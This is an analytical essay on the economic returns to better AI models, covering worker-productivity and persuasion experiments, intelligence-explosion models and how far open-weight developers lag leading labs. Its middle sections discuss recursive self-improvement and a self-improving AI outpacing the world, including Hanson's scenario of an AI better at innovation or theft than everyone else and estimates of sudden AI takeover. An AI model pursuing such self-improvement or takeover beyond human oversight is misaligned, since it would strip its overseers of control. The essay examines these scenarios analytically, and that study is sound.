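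Having any model made much more difference than having a newer one. Access to AI raised basic earnings per minute by 81 per cent, while each year of progress between models cut the time per task by about 8 per cent. At that rate, matching the gain from access would take roughly seven years of progress. A worker using a follower's year-old model therefore keeps most of the benefit.

Merali attributes 56 per cent of the yearly improvement to larger training runs and the rest to better methods, but the data can't support such an exact split. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a 6 per cent reduction in task time (p = 0.31). That implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about a 16 per cent reduction to a 6 per cent increase, so the experiment can't rule out that compute alone had no effect on speed.

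For tasks that involved only analysis and writing, Merali compared the quality of answers from people working alone, people working with AI, and AI alone. Graders scored each out of seven.

| Who did the work | Average grade | Effect of ten times the training compute |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 3.5 | – |
| AI alone | about 3.3 to over 6, depending on the model | 0.51 points higher |
| People with AI | about 4.35, whichever model they had | no detectable effect |

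People's edits improved weak models' answers but made strong models' answers worse. Workers earned the bonus for a grade of five, so those with the best models would often have made more money by submitting the AI's answer unchanged. They may not have recognised how good it was, or may have felt they ought to contribute something.

Returns to capability therefore depend on how an employer organises the work. If staff rewrite every draft, a better model raises speed but not quality, and a cheap model is nearly as good. Quality rises with every generation of models when the employer lets the model finish the job, at least until grades approach the maximum of seven. Demand for the best models could rise if companies gradually learn to leave more work to AI, even without further improvement in the models.

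One reason for caution is that tasks took an hour at most. Graders may also have liked the polished style of AI writing more than an employer would. Participants used a simple chat window with few tools, which probably explains why gains from AI were much smaller on tasks with many practical steps, such as making a project chart and emailing it.

### Persuasion

Persuasion seems to reach diminishing returns sooner than report writing. In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 24 models of very different sizes write short messages on ten American political issues, then measured the effect on the opinions of about 26,000 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Most of the difference came from whether a model could stay on topic and write coherently, which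 the larger models already did almost perfectly.

Skill may matter more in conversation than in a single message, which leaves little room for it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models in conversations with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Both mattered more than making the model larger. Developers without a frontier budget can use both methods, so persuasive AI will probably spread widely.

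This doesn't mean that AI can't persuade better than humans. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI beat debating champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. Getting people to give money is a harder test than getting them to state an opinion, so the study answers one of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaints about earlier experiments. But a comparison with people doesn't show how much a campaign would gain by replacing a good model with a slightly better one.

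### Ability and pay among people

Some writers look for returns to intelligence in human careers. In *The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability among Top Earners* (2023), the sociologists Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol compared the wages of about 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a cognitive test for military service. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

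The finding concerns the average ability of people at each wage. Testing whether extra intelligence stops raising pay would require the average wage of people at each level of ability. Suppose that ten people in a thousand are exceptionally able and each has a 30 per cent chance of reaching the top pay bracket, while the other 990 each have a 1 per cent chance. About three exceptional people and ten others would reach it. Most top earners would then be unexceptional, even though exceptional ability makes a person 30 times as likely to become one.

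The Swedish evidence also has limits. The test reports ability on a nine-point scale whose top grade covers about 4 per cent of people, so it can't show differences in ability within that group. Talented people may also choose interesting jobs over well-paid ones. And the plateau may not hold elsewhere. *Steeper at the Top*, a 2024 reply by Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö, finds that pay rises more steeply with ability at the top in Finland and Norway.

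The Swedish study is a reminder that rewards needn't follow ability, but even a firm result about people would be weak evidence about whether a better AI model is worth buying. People differ much less in ability than GPT-2 and the models of 2026 do. Employers also can't copy their best people, and wages depend on bargaining, family background and luck, which affect a model's price differently if at all.

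### Why reliability is worth more on long jobs

Most of this evidence comes from short tasks, but the case for paying more for a better model is strongest for long ones, where small mistakes accumulate. A better model raises a job's value even more than its success rate, because a failed job usually costs something to fix.

Suppose a job is worth $100 if the model completes it and costs $50 to repair if it fails. Errors are independent, and the model can't correct them.

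| Chance of getting each step right | Average value of a one-step job | Chance of completing a 100-step job | Average value of a 100-step job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | $97.00 | 13% | −$30 |
| 99% | $98.50 | 37% | $5 |
| 99.5% | $99.25 | 61% | $41 |
| 99.9% | $99.85 | 90% | $86 |

Raising a model's success rate per step from 99 to 99.5 per cent adds 75 cents to the value of a one-step job and $36 to the value of a 100-step job. A customer with 100-step jobs should pay the better developer many times as much, and should not use the 98 per cent model even if it's free.

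The advantage is largest in the middle. If a job has n steps and each goes wrong with a small probability ε, the chance of completing it is about e^(−nε). Halving the error rate raises that chance by

e^(−nε/2) − e^(−nε)

The gain from halving errors is largest when nε = 2 ln 2, or about 1.4 expected errors per job, where the completion rate rises from 25 to 50 per cent. Once the weaker model completes 95 per cent of jobs, halving its errors adds only about 2.5 percentage points. Returns therefore rise steeply while models are just becoming able to do a job, then flatten once followers can do it reliably.

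Errors usually do less harm in real work. Programmers can have an agent run tests after each change, which catches many errors before they spread, and managers can divide a long job into shorter ones. Both practices reduce the value of a more reliable model. Checking is harder when nobody can tell a good result from a bad one until the end, as with a research project or a business strategy.

### Sorting work by its returns

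The evidence supports a rough classification. "Steady" here means each tenfold increase in compute, or each year of progress, brings a similar gain, so the return per dollar still falls as spending grows.

| Returns to a better model | Kind of work | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Flat beyond a threshold | Reading digits | Accuracy is near its maximum |
| | Translation and trivia | Customers choose cheap models on OpenRouter |
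| | Quality of reports that people rewrite | Merali's 2025 experiment |
| | Short political messages | Hackenburg and colleagues' 2024 experiment |
| Steady | Speed of professionals using a chatbot | Merali's 2025 experiment, for yearly progress |
| | Quality of reports that AI writes alone | Merali's 2025 experiment, up to a grade of about six |
| Rising faster near the top | Long jobs without checks along the way | Arithmetic and artificial tests, but no measured prices |
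| | Contests against an opponent with AI | Arithmetic, but no measured prices |
| Unclear | Programming | Customers choose stronger models, but rarely the best |
| | Legal work | Cheap models on OpenRouter, frontier models according to SemiAnalysis |
| No direct evidence | Negotiation, scientific discovery, managing a project for months | None of these studies tested them |

The rows with the best evidence describe work that many developers could supply, while the rows where a few developers would have a lasting advantage rest mostly on calculation. This may be because the advantage is less common than the calculations suggest, or because half-hour experiments are much easier to run than six-month ones. OpenRouter's data can't supply the missing evidence, because they record how many tokens a customer bought but not whether the job succeeded.

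A company could get better evidence from an experiment that randomly gives some teams the best model and others a year-old one, lets both run projects lasting several months, and records what each project earned and how much people had to fix. If the better model's advantage grew with project length, that would be the strongest evidence yet that customers will keep paying for the best models.

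## Whether AI research itself has increasing returns

AI research differs from other uses of AI because its product is a better AI, which might then do the research faster. A model that translates a contract, by contrast, is no better at translation afterwards. Returns to capability could therefore be flat in most of the economy but increasing in AI research, and a developer whose AI is slightly better at research could see its lead grow.

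In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one far better than any human at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Recent writers often focus on a software intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research and progress keeps accelerating without the developer adding chips or human staff. This could be especially fast because nobody would have to build new chip factories first.

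### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked how much extra intelligence an AI would gain by using its intelligence to improve itself. He called this the return on cognitive reinvestment and illustrated it with a nuclear pile, where the reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average and dies out if it leads to fewer. In the first human-made pile to sustain a reaction, in Chicago in 1942, the average was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Some of the neutrons emerged after a delay, without which the number would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same average. An intelligence explosion would likewise depend on how long each round of improvement takes as well as how much it yields.

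Yudkowsky expected high returns, and human evolution is a large part of his evidence. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he sees no sign that each step in intelligence is exponentially harder than the last. People also invented farming, science and computers but couldn't use them to enlarge or speed up their own brains, whereas an AI could use its inventions to improve itself in these ways. He admits that this short version of the argument is greatly simplified. Scaling laws give less support for high returns, since each equal improvement in a language model's performance takes several times as much compute as the one before.

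High returns needn't produce a single winner. Yudkowsky argues that although knowledge builds on knowledge, the most advanced country doesn't pull ever further ahead because knowledge spreads to other countries. When he was writing, China's economy was growing at about 8 per cent a year and Australia's at about 3 per cent, because China could easily adopt what others had discovered. Early humans did pull ahead of chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements could not spread to chimpanzees.

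He therefore expected a "local" explosion, with one winner, if a few secretive projects were building AIs so different that an improvement to one was useless to another. If AIs were similar and their developers published or sold most improvements, the explosion would be "global" and no single project could pull far ahead. Yudkowsky leaned towards the local version, mainly because he thought the returns would be very large, but he took the global version more seriously because sharing improvements among open-source chess programs had sped up progress. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which favours the global version, but developers have become more secretive, which favours the local one.

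The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky on the subject for years. *The Age of Em*, Hanson's book on a future economy of machine minds, describes the scenario he doubts, in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big improvement to an AI's design. That improvement quickly leads to others, until the AI is better at innovation or theft than the rest of the world put together (passage reproduced in Muehlhauser 2016).

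Hanson, in *Foom Debate, Again*, replies that the growth rate of the world's overall capacity has made a large and lasting jump only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Dozens of other new factors came and went over the same few million years without causing such a jump. Each jump spread its gains more equally than the one before, and he thinks all three happened mainly because people found better ways to share innovations. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his view, many people improve many technologies, and each improvement becomes a starting point for someone else, as gears did for the steam engine and the steam engine did for the railway.

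Hanson later put the probability of a sudden takeover by a self-improving AI well below 1 per cent. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he argues that such a takeover would require an advance that is unusually large, improves abilities of all kinds and stays secret within one project for a long time. He considers each of these rare and the combination much rarer.

Three jumps in growth are very little evidence, and Hanson calls the lesson he draws from them weak. He does seem to have been right about the team with tiny resources, since the leading AI projects now spend tens of billions of dollars a year. But this doesn't make a single winner less likely, because a company with a noticeable share of the world's AI chips needs a much smaller advance to pull ahead than a tiny team would.

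### The return condition

Whether research can speed itself up in this way depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better software lets the same chips do more research, but researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work.

Call the amount of research that a developer's AI can do in a month its research capacity, and let r be the number of times capacity doubles when cumulative research effort doubles:

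capacity ∝ (cumulative effort)^r

A developer that has done 100 researcher-years of work needs another 100 to double the total, then 200, then 400. Each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, while capacity has grown by a factor of 2^r. The time needed therefore changes by a factor of

2 / 2^r = 2^(1−r)

Progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 1.2, capacity grows 2.3-fold each time and the next doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last. If r is 0.8, capacity grows only 1.74-fold and the next doubling takes 15 per cent longer.

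The table assumes that the first doubling of cumulative effort takes a year. It also includes a rival with just as many chips that follows the same path six months later.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for five doublings of effort | 46 months | 81 months |
| Research capacity by then (start = 1) | 64 | 16 |
| Time for ten doublings of effort | 70 months | 242 months |
| Research capacity by then | 4,096 | 256 |
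| Leader's capacity relative to the rival's, at the start | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
| After five doublings | 2.1 times | 1.2 times |
| After ten doublings | 4.0 times | 1.1 times |

When r is 0.8, progress slows but continues, and a six-month lag matters less and less. When r is 1.2, a rival six months behind falls further and further behind, even though it makes no mistakes and doesn't slow down. At this value the formula gives infinite capacity after 7.7 years, so some limit it leaves out would have to slow growth before then.

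A rival with fewer chips would do much worse. If it had a tenth of the leader's chips and learned nothing from the leader, every step would take it ten times as long. The delay would be shorter if researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's work. If ten times as many researchers progress only about three times as fast, the rival would take about three times as long.

Nobody has yet observed AI research without people, so economists estimate r from historical data. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, measured by the number of human researchers. They conclude that software has probably improved faster, which would mean r is above 1. If so, they think the first systems able to do all AI research could produce far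 more advanced ones within months.

Other estimates fall on both sides of 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), which also models how far software is from its ultimate limits, gives a central value of 1.2 based on computer vision, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. A 2024 study of computer chess estimated 0.83. For language models, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated 1.89, but they warned that the data behind the whole debate are less reliable than most people realise, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. They would prefer experiments to more historical estimates.

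### Tadepalli's two conditions

Using a single value of r for AI research assumes that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. The economist Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

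Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks, all of them necessary. In this model, "capability" has the narrow meaning of the share of tasks that AI can do at all, α. "Efficiency" is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks. Suppose the developer has L human researchers, and its AI does as much work as X of them. Research capacity is then

R = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

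The parameter σ measures how easily progress on one task makes up for a lack of progress on another. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, which makes the tasks complements, like the physical work and thinking in Kording and Marinescu's model. If AI can do so many tasks that its work is spread too thinly, people help with them too, and capacity is L + X.

For a developer with 100 human researchers, the formula gives these capacities, measured in human researchers:

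| | AI does the work of 500 people | AI does the work of 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do 50% of tasks | 367 | 523 |
| AI can do 90% of tasks | 600 | 4,180 |

Making the AI ten times as efficient raises capacity from 367 to only 523. Even unlimited efficiency couldn't raise it above 591, because 100 people would still have to do half of the tasks. Extending the AI to 90 per cent of tasks without making it more efficient doesn't help much either, because the same amount of AI work is spread over more tasks. The two improvements together raise capacity more than elevenfold.

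An explosion therefore requires two returns to exceed 1. Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling imposed by human-only tasks (591 in the example) doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

In Tadepalli's baseline, efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grow about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these two figures gives efficiency returns of 1.07. No list of all AI research tasks exists, so the capability estimate relies on METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that previously only people could do. He attributes 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons to software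 and the rest to extra compute, which a software explosion wouldn't have.

| | Baseline | 95 per cent interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

On the baseline figures, each doubling of research effort raises the ceiling set by human-only tasks about 11-fold but makes AI only 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed for an explosion. Reducing efficiency returns by about 6 per cent would prevent an explosion at the baseline. Efficiency had the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of the 200,000 simulations.

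The 49 per cent is the share of simulations that ended in an explosion when the inputs varied across the range of published estimates. Tadepalli stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion. The published estimates differ widely on efficiency, and 85 per cent of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress ended in an explosion, compared with none in the slowest fifth.

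The baseline combines four measurements of efficiency. One is the 3.2-fold yearly fall in the price of open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, excluding hardware gains. Used alone, it would put efficiency returns at 1.36. The lowest measurement, about 1.1-fold a year, would put them at 0.10. It counts only improvements that work equally well in small and large training runs, which excludes the transformer. That is probably too strict, since a developer with a large but fixed stock of chips could still benefit from inventing something as good as the transformer. But the low figure suggests that a rate measured while compute was growing may not continue once compute stops growing.

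### Whether experiments need scarce compute

Tadepalli's model includes the chips that run AI researchers but leaves out the chips that run their experiments, which he acknowledges could be one of the biggest obstacles to an explosion. A developer with enough chips for 100 large experiments a month can run only 100, even if a million AI researchers are proposing them. Eth and Davidson take seriously both this problem and the months it takes to train each new generation of models, but they reply that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so both could keep getting faster.

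The crucial unknown is how easily extra thought can replace extra experiments. According to Tadepalli, existing estimates range from not at all to quite easily.

One way to need fewer experiments is to choose them better. If an AI could learn as much from 100 experiments as a human expert learns from 200, a shortage of chips for experiments would be less of an obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

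However, the best ideas in AI research may show their value only in very large training runs, so even an excellent researcher would need to do those runs. Tadepalli's model can't settle this because it represents better-than-human research judgement only as an efficiency gain.

Forethought's article on scale-dependent algorithms gives reasons to adjust the odds in either direction. Many past improvements helped only because training runs kept growing, so progress with fixed chips might be slower than the historical record suggests. But larger runs also reveal methods that looked useless in smaller ones. If an explosion began when developers could do training runs of 10^32 operations, they might find many improvements that nobody could have noticed at 10^27. In that case, the developers with the biggest clusters would have the most to discover.

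Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that millions of AI researchers might make less progress than their number suggests, because somebody has to divide the work among them and combine the results. Some research is also hard to divide. The tenth step of a proof may depend on the ninth, for example, so adding researchers may not speed it up.

### What developers reported in 2026

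AI was clearly doing a growing share of AI research by the end of 2026, but it's much less clear that this made research faster. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI expected overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of activity, such as code written and experiments run.

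According to a follow-up in November, OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). OpenAI's own figure for March was 23 per cent. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing code for running models.

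A rough calculation shows why overall progress can be modest despite such figures. Suppose a researcher's whole job consisted of two-to-four-hour tasks, and an agent's successes took none of the researcher's time. An agent that completed 46 per cent of the tasks would multiply the researcher's output by at most 1/(1 − 0.46), or 1.85, compared with 1.3 in March. The real gain is probably smaller, because people have to check the agents' work and redo the failures, and because researchers may hand over the tasks that suit agents best. At a 90 per cent success rate, the same formula would give 10, so most of the acceleration would come from automating the last few tasks.

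Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, went further in an interview published at the end of November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. But the article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much weaker than progress that accelerates without more chips or people. AI could help a great deal in this way and still only make up for ideas getting harder to find.

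### Sudden improvements with more than one explanation

A better test is whether AI capabilities have started to improve faster. OpenAI's pretraining loss has started to fall faster, and Cotra and Denain date the change to February 2026. AIs doing research could have helped to cause this, but so could accumulated human research. gw considers the human research explanation "the null hypothesis to beat", and points out that OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from around March, known as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have been long enough for another large training run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three to four months.

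Other measures didn't show the same jump. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers suggest this may be because models differ in how well they use long outputs. If so, a model could become much better at predicting the next token without improving as much on tests that let it write at length. METR says its note on this was reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

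AI agents doing research almost certainly didn't cause an earlier acceleration in AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, when agents could do very little research. The timing roughly matches the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, thinks Anthropic's recent acceleration may have the same cause as OpenAI's earlier one. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have begun large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning about a year after OpenAI. If AI assistance had caused the second acceleration, one might expect the frontier to have sped up twice, to four times its original pace. Instead,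 each company sped up once, by a similar amount.

This reading would also be encouraging for companies behind the leader, because it would mean that a major new training method spread from one company to another in about a year. The company that adopted it later has since caught up.

Outsiders can't easily check any of these explanations. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it all.

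### Who would gain from an explosion

Anthropic described the removed material as confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". It evidently believes that it knows things its competitors don't and that they could use this knowledge. Yudkowsky's local explosion requires that kind of lead, but the lead is fragile if rivals can use the same knowledge. A leaked document or a few departing employees could give a rival the benefit of months of automated research.

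The speed of imitation matters as much as the value of r. In the earlier example with r = 1.2, a rival six months behind had a quarter of the leader's research capacity after ten doublings. If it could copy each discovery after three months, it would have about half. But with a constant delay, the leader's advantage still grows, because each month brings more progress than the last. The gap would stop growing only if imitation sped up along with research. That might happen, because an AI that invents methods quickly could probably also reconstruct a rival's methods quickly.

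*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* argues that self-improvement leads to a single winner only if it is the fastest way to make progress, a condition that the usual argument leaves out. If a developer can improve its AI faster by hiring people, buying chips and reading other developers' papers, its progress will depend mostly on things that rivals can also buy.

They can also buy research done by AI. Yudkowsky thought a developer with a sufficiently powerful discovery would keep it to itself, since using it exclusively would be worth more than any price a competitor could pay. Selling less powerful discoveries to many customers earns more than keeping them exclusive. Leading developers have so far kept their methods secret while selling access to most of their best models.

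Followers could gain a great deal from AI agents that do research. Suppose a leader has 1,000 researchers and a follower has 50, and each can afford agents that do the work of another 2,000. The leader's advantage in research labour shrinks from 20:1 to about 1.5:1. OpenAI's median researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, which would come to about $600,000 over 250 working days. According to Udinmwen, the heaviest users there used as much as $23,000 worth a day. Use at the median rate by 100 researchers would cost a follower $60 million a year, which is far too much for most start-ups but modest beside a billion-dollar training run.

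That advantage would disappear if the leaders kept their best AI researchers for themselves, and it would be much smaller if experiments were the bottleneck. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's chips could rent plenty of AI researchers but have too few chips to test their ideas. Cheap research labour helps followers most when it can easily replace compute, which is also when Eth and Davidson's explosion is most likely. The leader would then be accelerating too, so a follower would have to adopt the new tools quickly.

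Developers might choose to slow an intelligence explosion. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that they must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight while they remain uncertain about alignment. OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed that companies adopt common limits on measures such as pretraining loss, and cross each limit only after they get better at understanding and monitoring their models. Other developers would have time to catch up if the leaders alone kept to such limits, but the existing gaps might change little if everyone did.

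An explosion would also have to end, because software can't become infinitely efficient. A leader that reached the limit would have to wait for more chips. Followers could then reach the same efficiency, unless the leader had used its advantage to stop them. After that, developers would differ mainly in how many chips they had.

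## How far followers lag, and when a short lead is decisive

A leader can exploit its advantage only until its rivals catch up. In 2026 the best open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models had two to ten months earlier, depending on who measured the lag and how. Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, because the leading developers keep the weights of their best models private and many followers publish theirs.

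### Looking back for a match

The simplest way to measure a follower's lag is to find when a closed model first scored as well as the follower's model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that puts old and new models on a common scale. The Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because no better open model had come out in the meantime. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Fable 5.2, the best closed model on sale, scored 368.

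Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day until a follower releases something better. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. If that happened on 27 July, the planned date given in Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), K3 was 195 days behind by the time K3.1 Pro replaced it. Someone measuring Moonshot's lag that autumn could have reported anything from two months to more than six months.

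Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's time horizons instead. It estimates that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, and that the closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months. The lag is the time that task length takes to grow 1.74-fold:

5.5 × log2(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

With METR's more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the same ratio would imply a lag of 2.9 months. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But Epoch AI found almost the same lag as the report did, an average of four months, on its own capability index for the first five months of 2026.

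Followers seem to be further behind in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months there in October 2026, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of the previous version, GLM-5.2, which came out in June. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 did as well as a closed model released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older.

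That lag was shorter than the six to ten months the institute measured for most of 2025. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before April 2026, when the institute saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing. The longer lag that Epoch AI found in October may partly reflect those jumps.

### Why the figures differ

A test that nearly every model passes can hide the lag. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, gives an example. GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 both scored 91 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. But on PortBench, a private test that involves rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 per cent. GLM-5.2 also did significantly worse there than Opus 4.6, a model four months older, although Z.ai had described GLM-5.2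 as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding.

For this reason, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue against using one set of benchmarks for all models in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for SemiAnalysis. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and test each era's models on the benchmarks that mattered at the time. In each era, a leading developer jumps ahead, and others work out what it did and close the gap. With each new era, open models have taken half as long to match the closed model that began it.

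*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, seems to contradict this. It uses 17 benchmarks to measure how long after a closed model first reaches a certain score an open model does the same. By this measure the lag was shortest in January 2025 and has grown since. Both findings could be right, because Cloutier and colleagues measure how long followers take to match the first model of an era, a target that stays fixed while the leaders keep improving. Three eras also provide only two halvings, which is very little evidence for a trend.

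The LessWrong analysis also found a lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks, compared with four to six on public ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, and followers may do this more than leaders, which would make their lag on public benchmarks look shorter. But people who run private tests often use outside hosts for open models to keep the questions secret, and if a host runs a model badly, the lag looks longer than it is.

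| Follower | Measured on | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Amazon Ergo | General index | 175 days at release, 177 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Best open models, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Best open models, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI's index | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | US government tests | About 6 months overall, 4 months in cybersecurity |
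| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 | US government tests | About 8 months |
| Best open models, 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Best open models, 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

All these figures measure the age of closed models that followers have already matched, so they don't measure how long followers will take to match today's leader. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 31 points below Fable 5.2 in December, and nobody could yet know how long that gap would last.

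### Models that are not on sale

Most of these measurements also count the lag from when a leader releases a model, although the leader may have been using it for months. In April 2026, the UK institute reported one of its largest jumps in cyber capability from Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale. Mythos Preview scored 80 per cent on PortBench, 19 points more than Opus 4.8, the best Anthropic model that ordinary customers could use before June.

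Followers also finish their models before they release them, so the true lag exceeds the public lag only by the difference between the leader's delay and the follower's. If a leader uses a model privately for 90 days before release, a follower waits 20 days, and the public lag is 93 days, the true lag is 163 days (93 + 90 − 20). This doesn't matter to customers, who can buy only what is on sale, but it matters a great deal in a contest between developers, where the leader can use models it hasn't released.

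### How followers keep up

A lag of a few months is surprisingly short, given how much less the followers spend. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai, two of the main Chinese developers, combined. At the growth rates in the meek-models calculation, a follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute would be about ten and a half months behind.

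Followers save some of that time by copying methods. With limited information, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 matched it on several benchmarks 4.3 months later. Just knowing that an approach works also helps, because a follower can then commit people and chips to it with less risk.

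Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and a developer can build on weights that another has published. DeepSeek, for example, built smaller versions of R1 on Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models. But leaders can read the same papers and download the same weights. They also attract staff from followers and pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying methods can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

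### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation favours followers more clearly. A developer gives a stronger model many questions or tasks, records its answers and trains a weaker model on them. The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's work or invent new tasks for it to practise on. Leading developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about followers who distil a competitor's model without permission.

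About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, a tiny fraction of the data used in pretraining. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 73 per cent on the AIME mathematics competition, close to R1's 80 per cent, but one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 29 per cent.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. If it cuts it three- to fivefold, a tenfold compute disadvantage shrinks to between two- and 3.3-fold. At the meek-models growth rates, the follower would then lag by roughly three to five and a half months, close to most of the general measurements. The match may be a coincidence, because nobody has measured the saving from distillation well.

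### The dispute over Chinese developers

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says the campaigns broke its terms of service. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' outputs.

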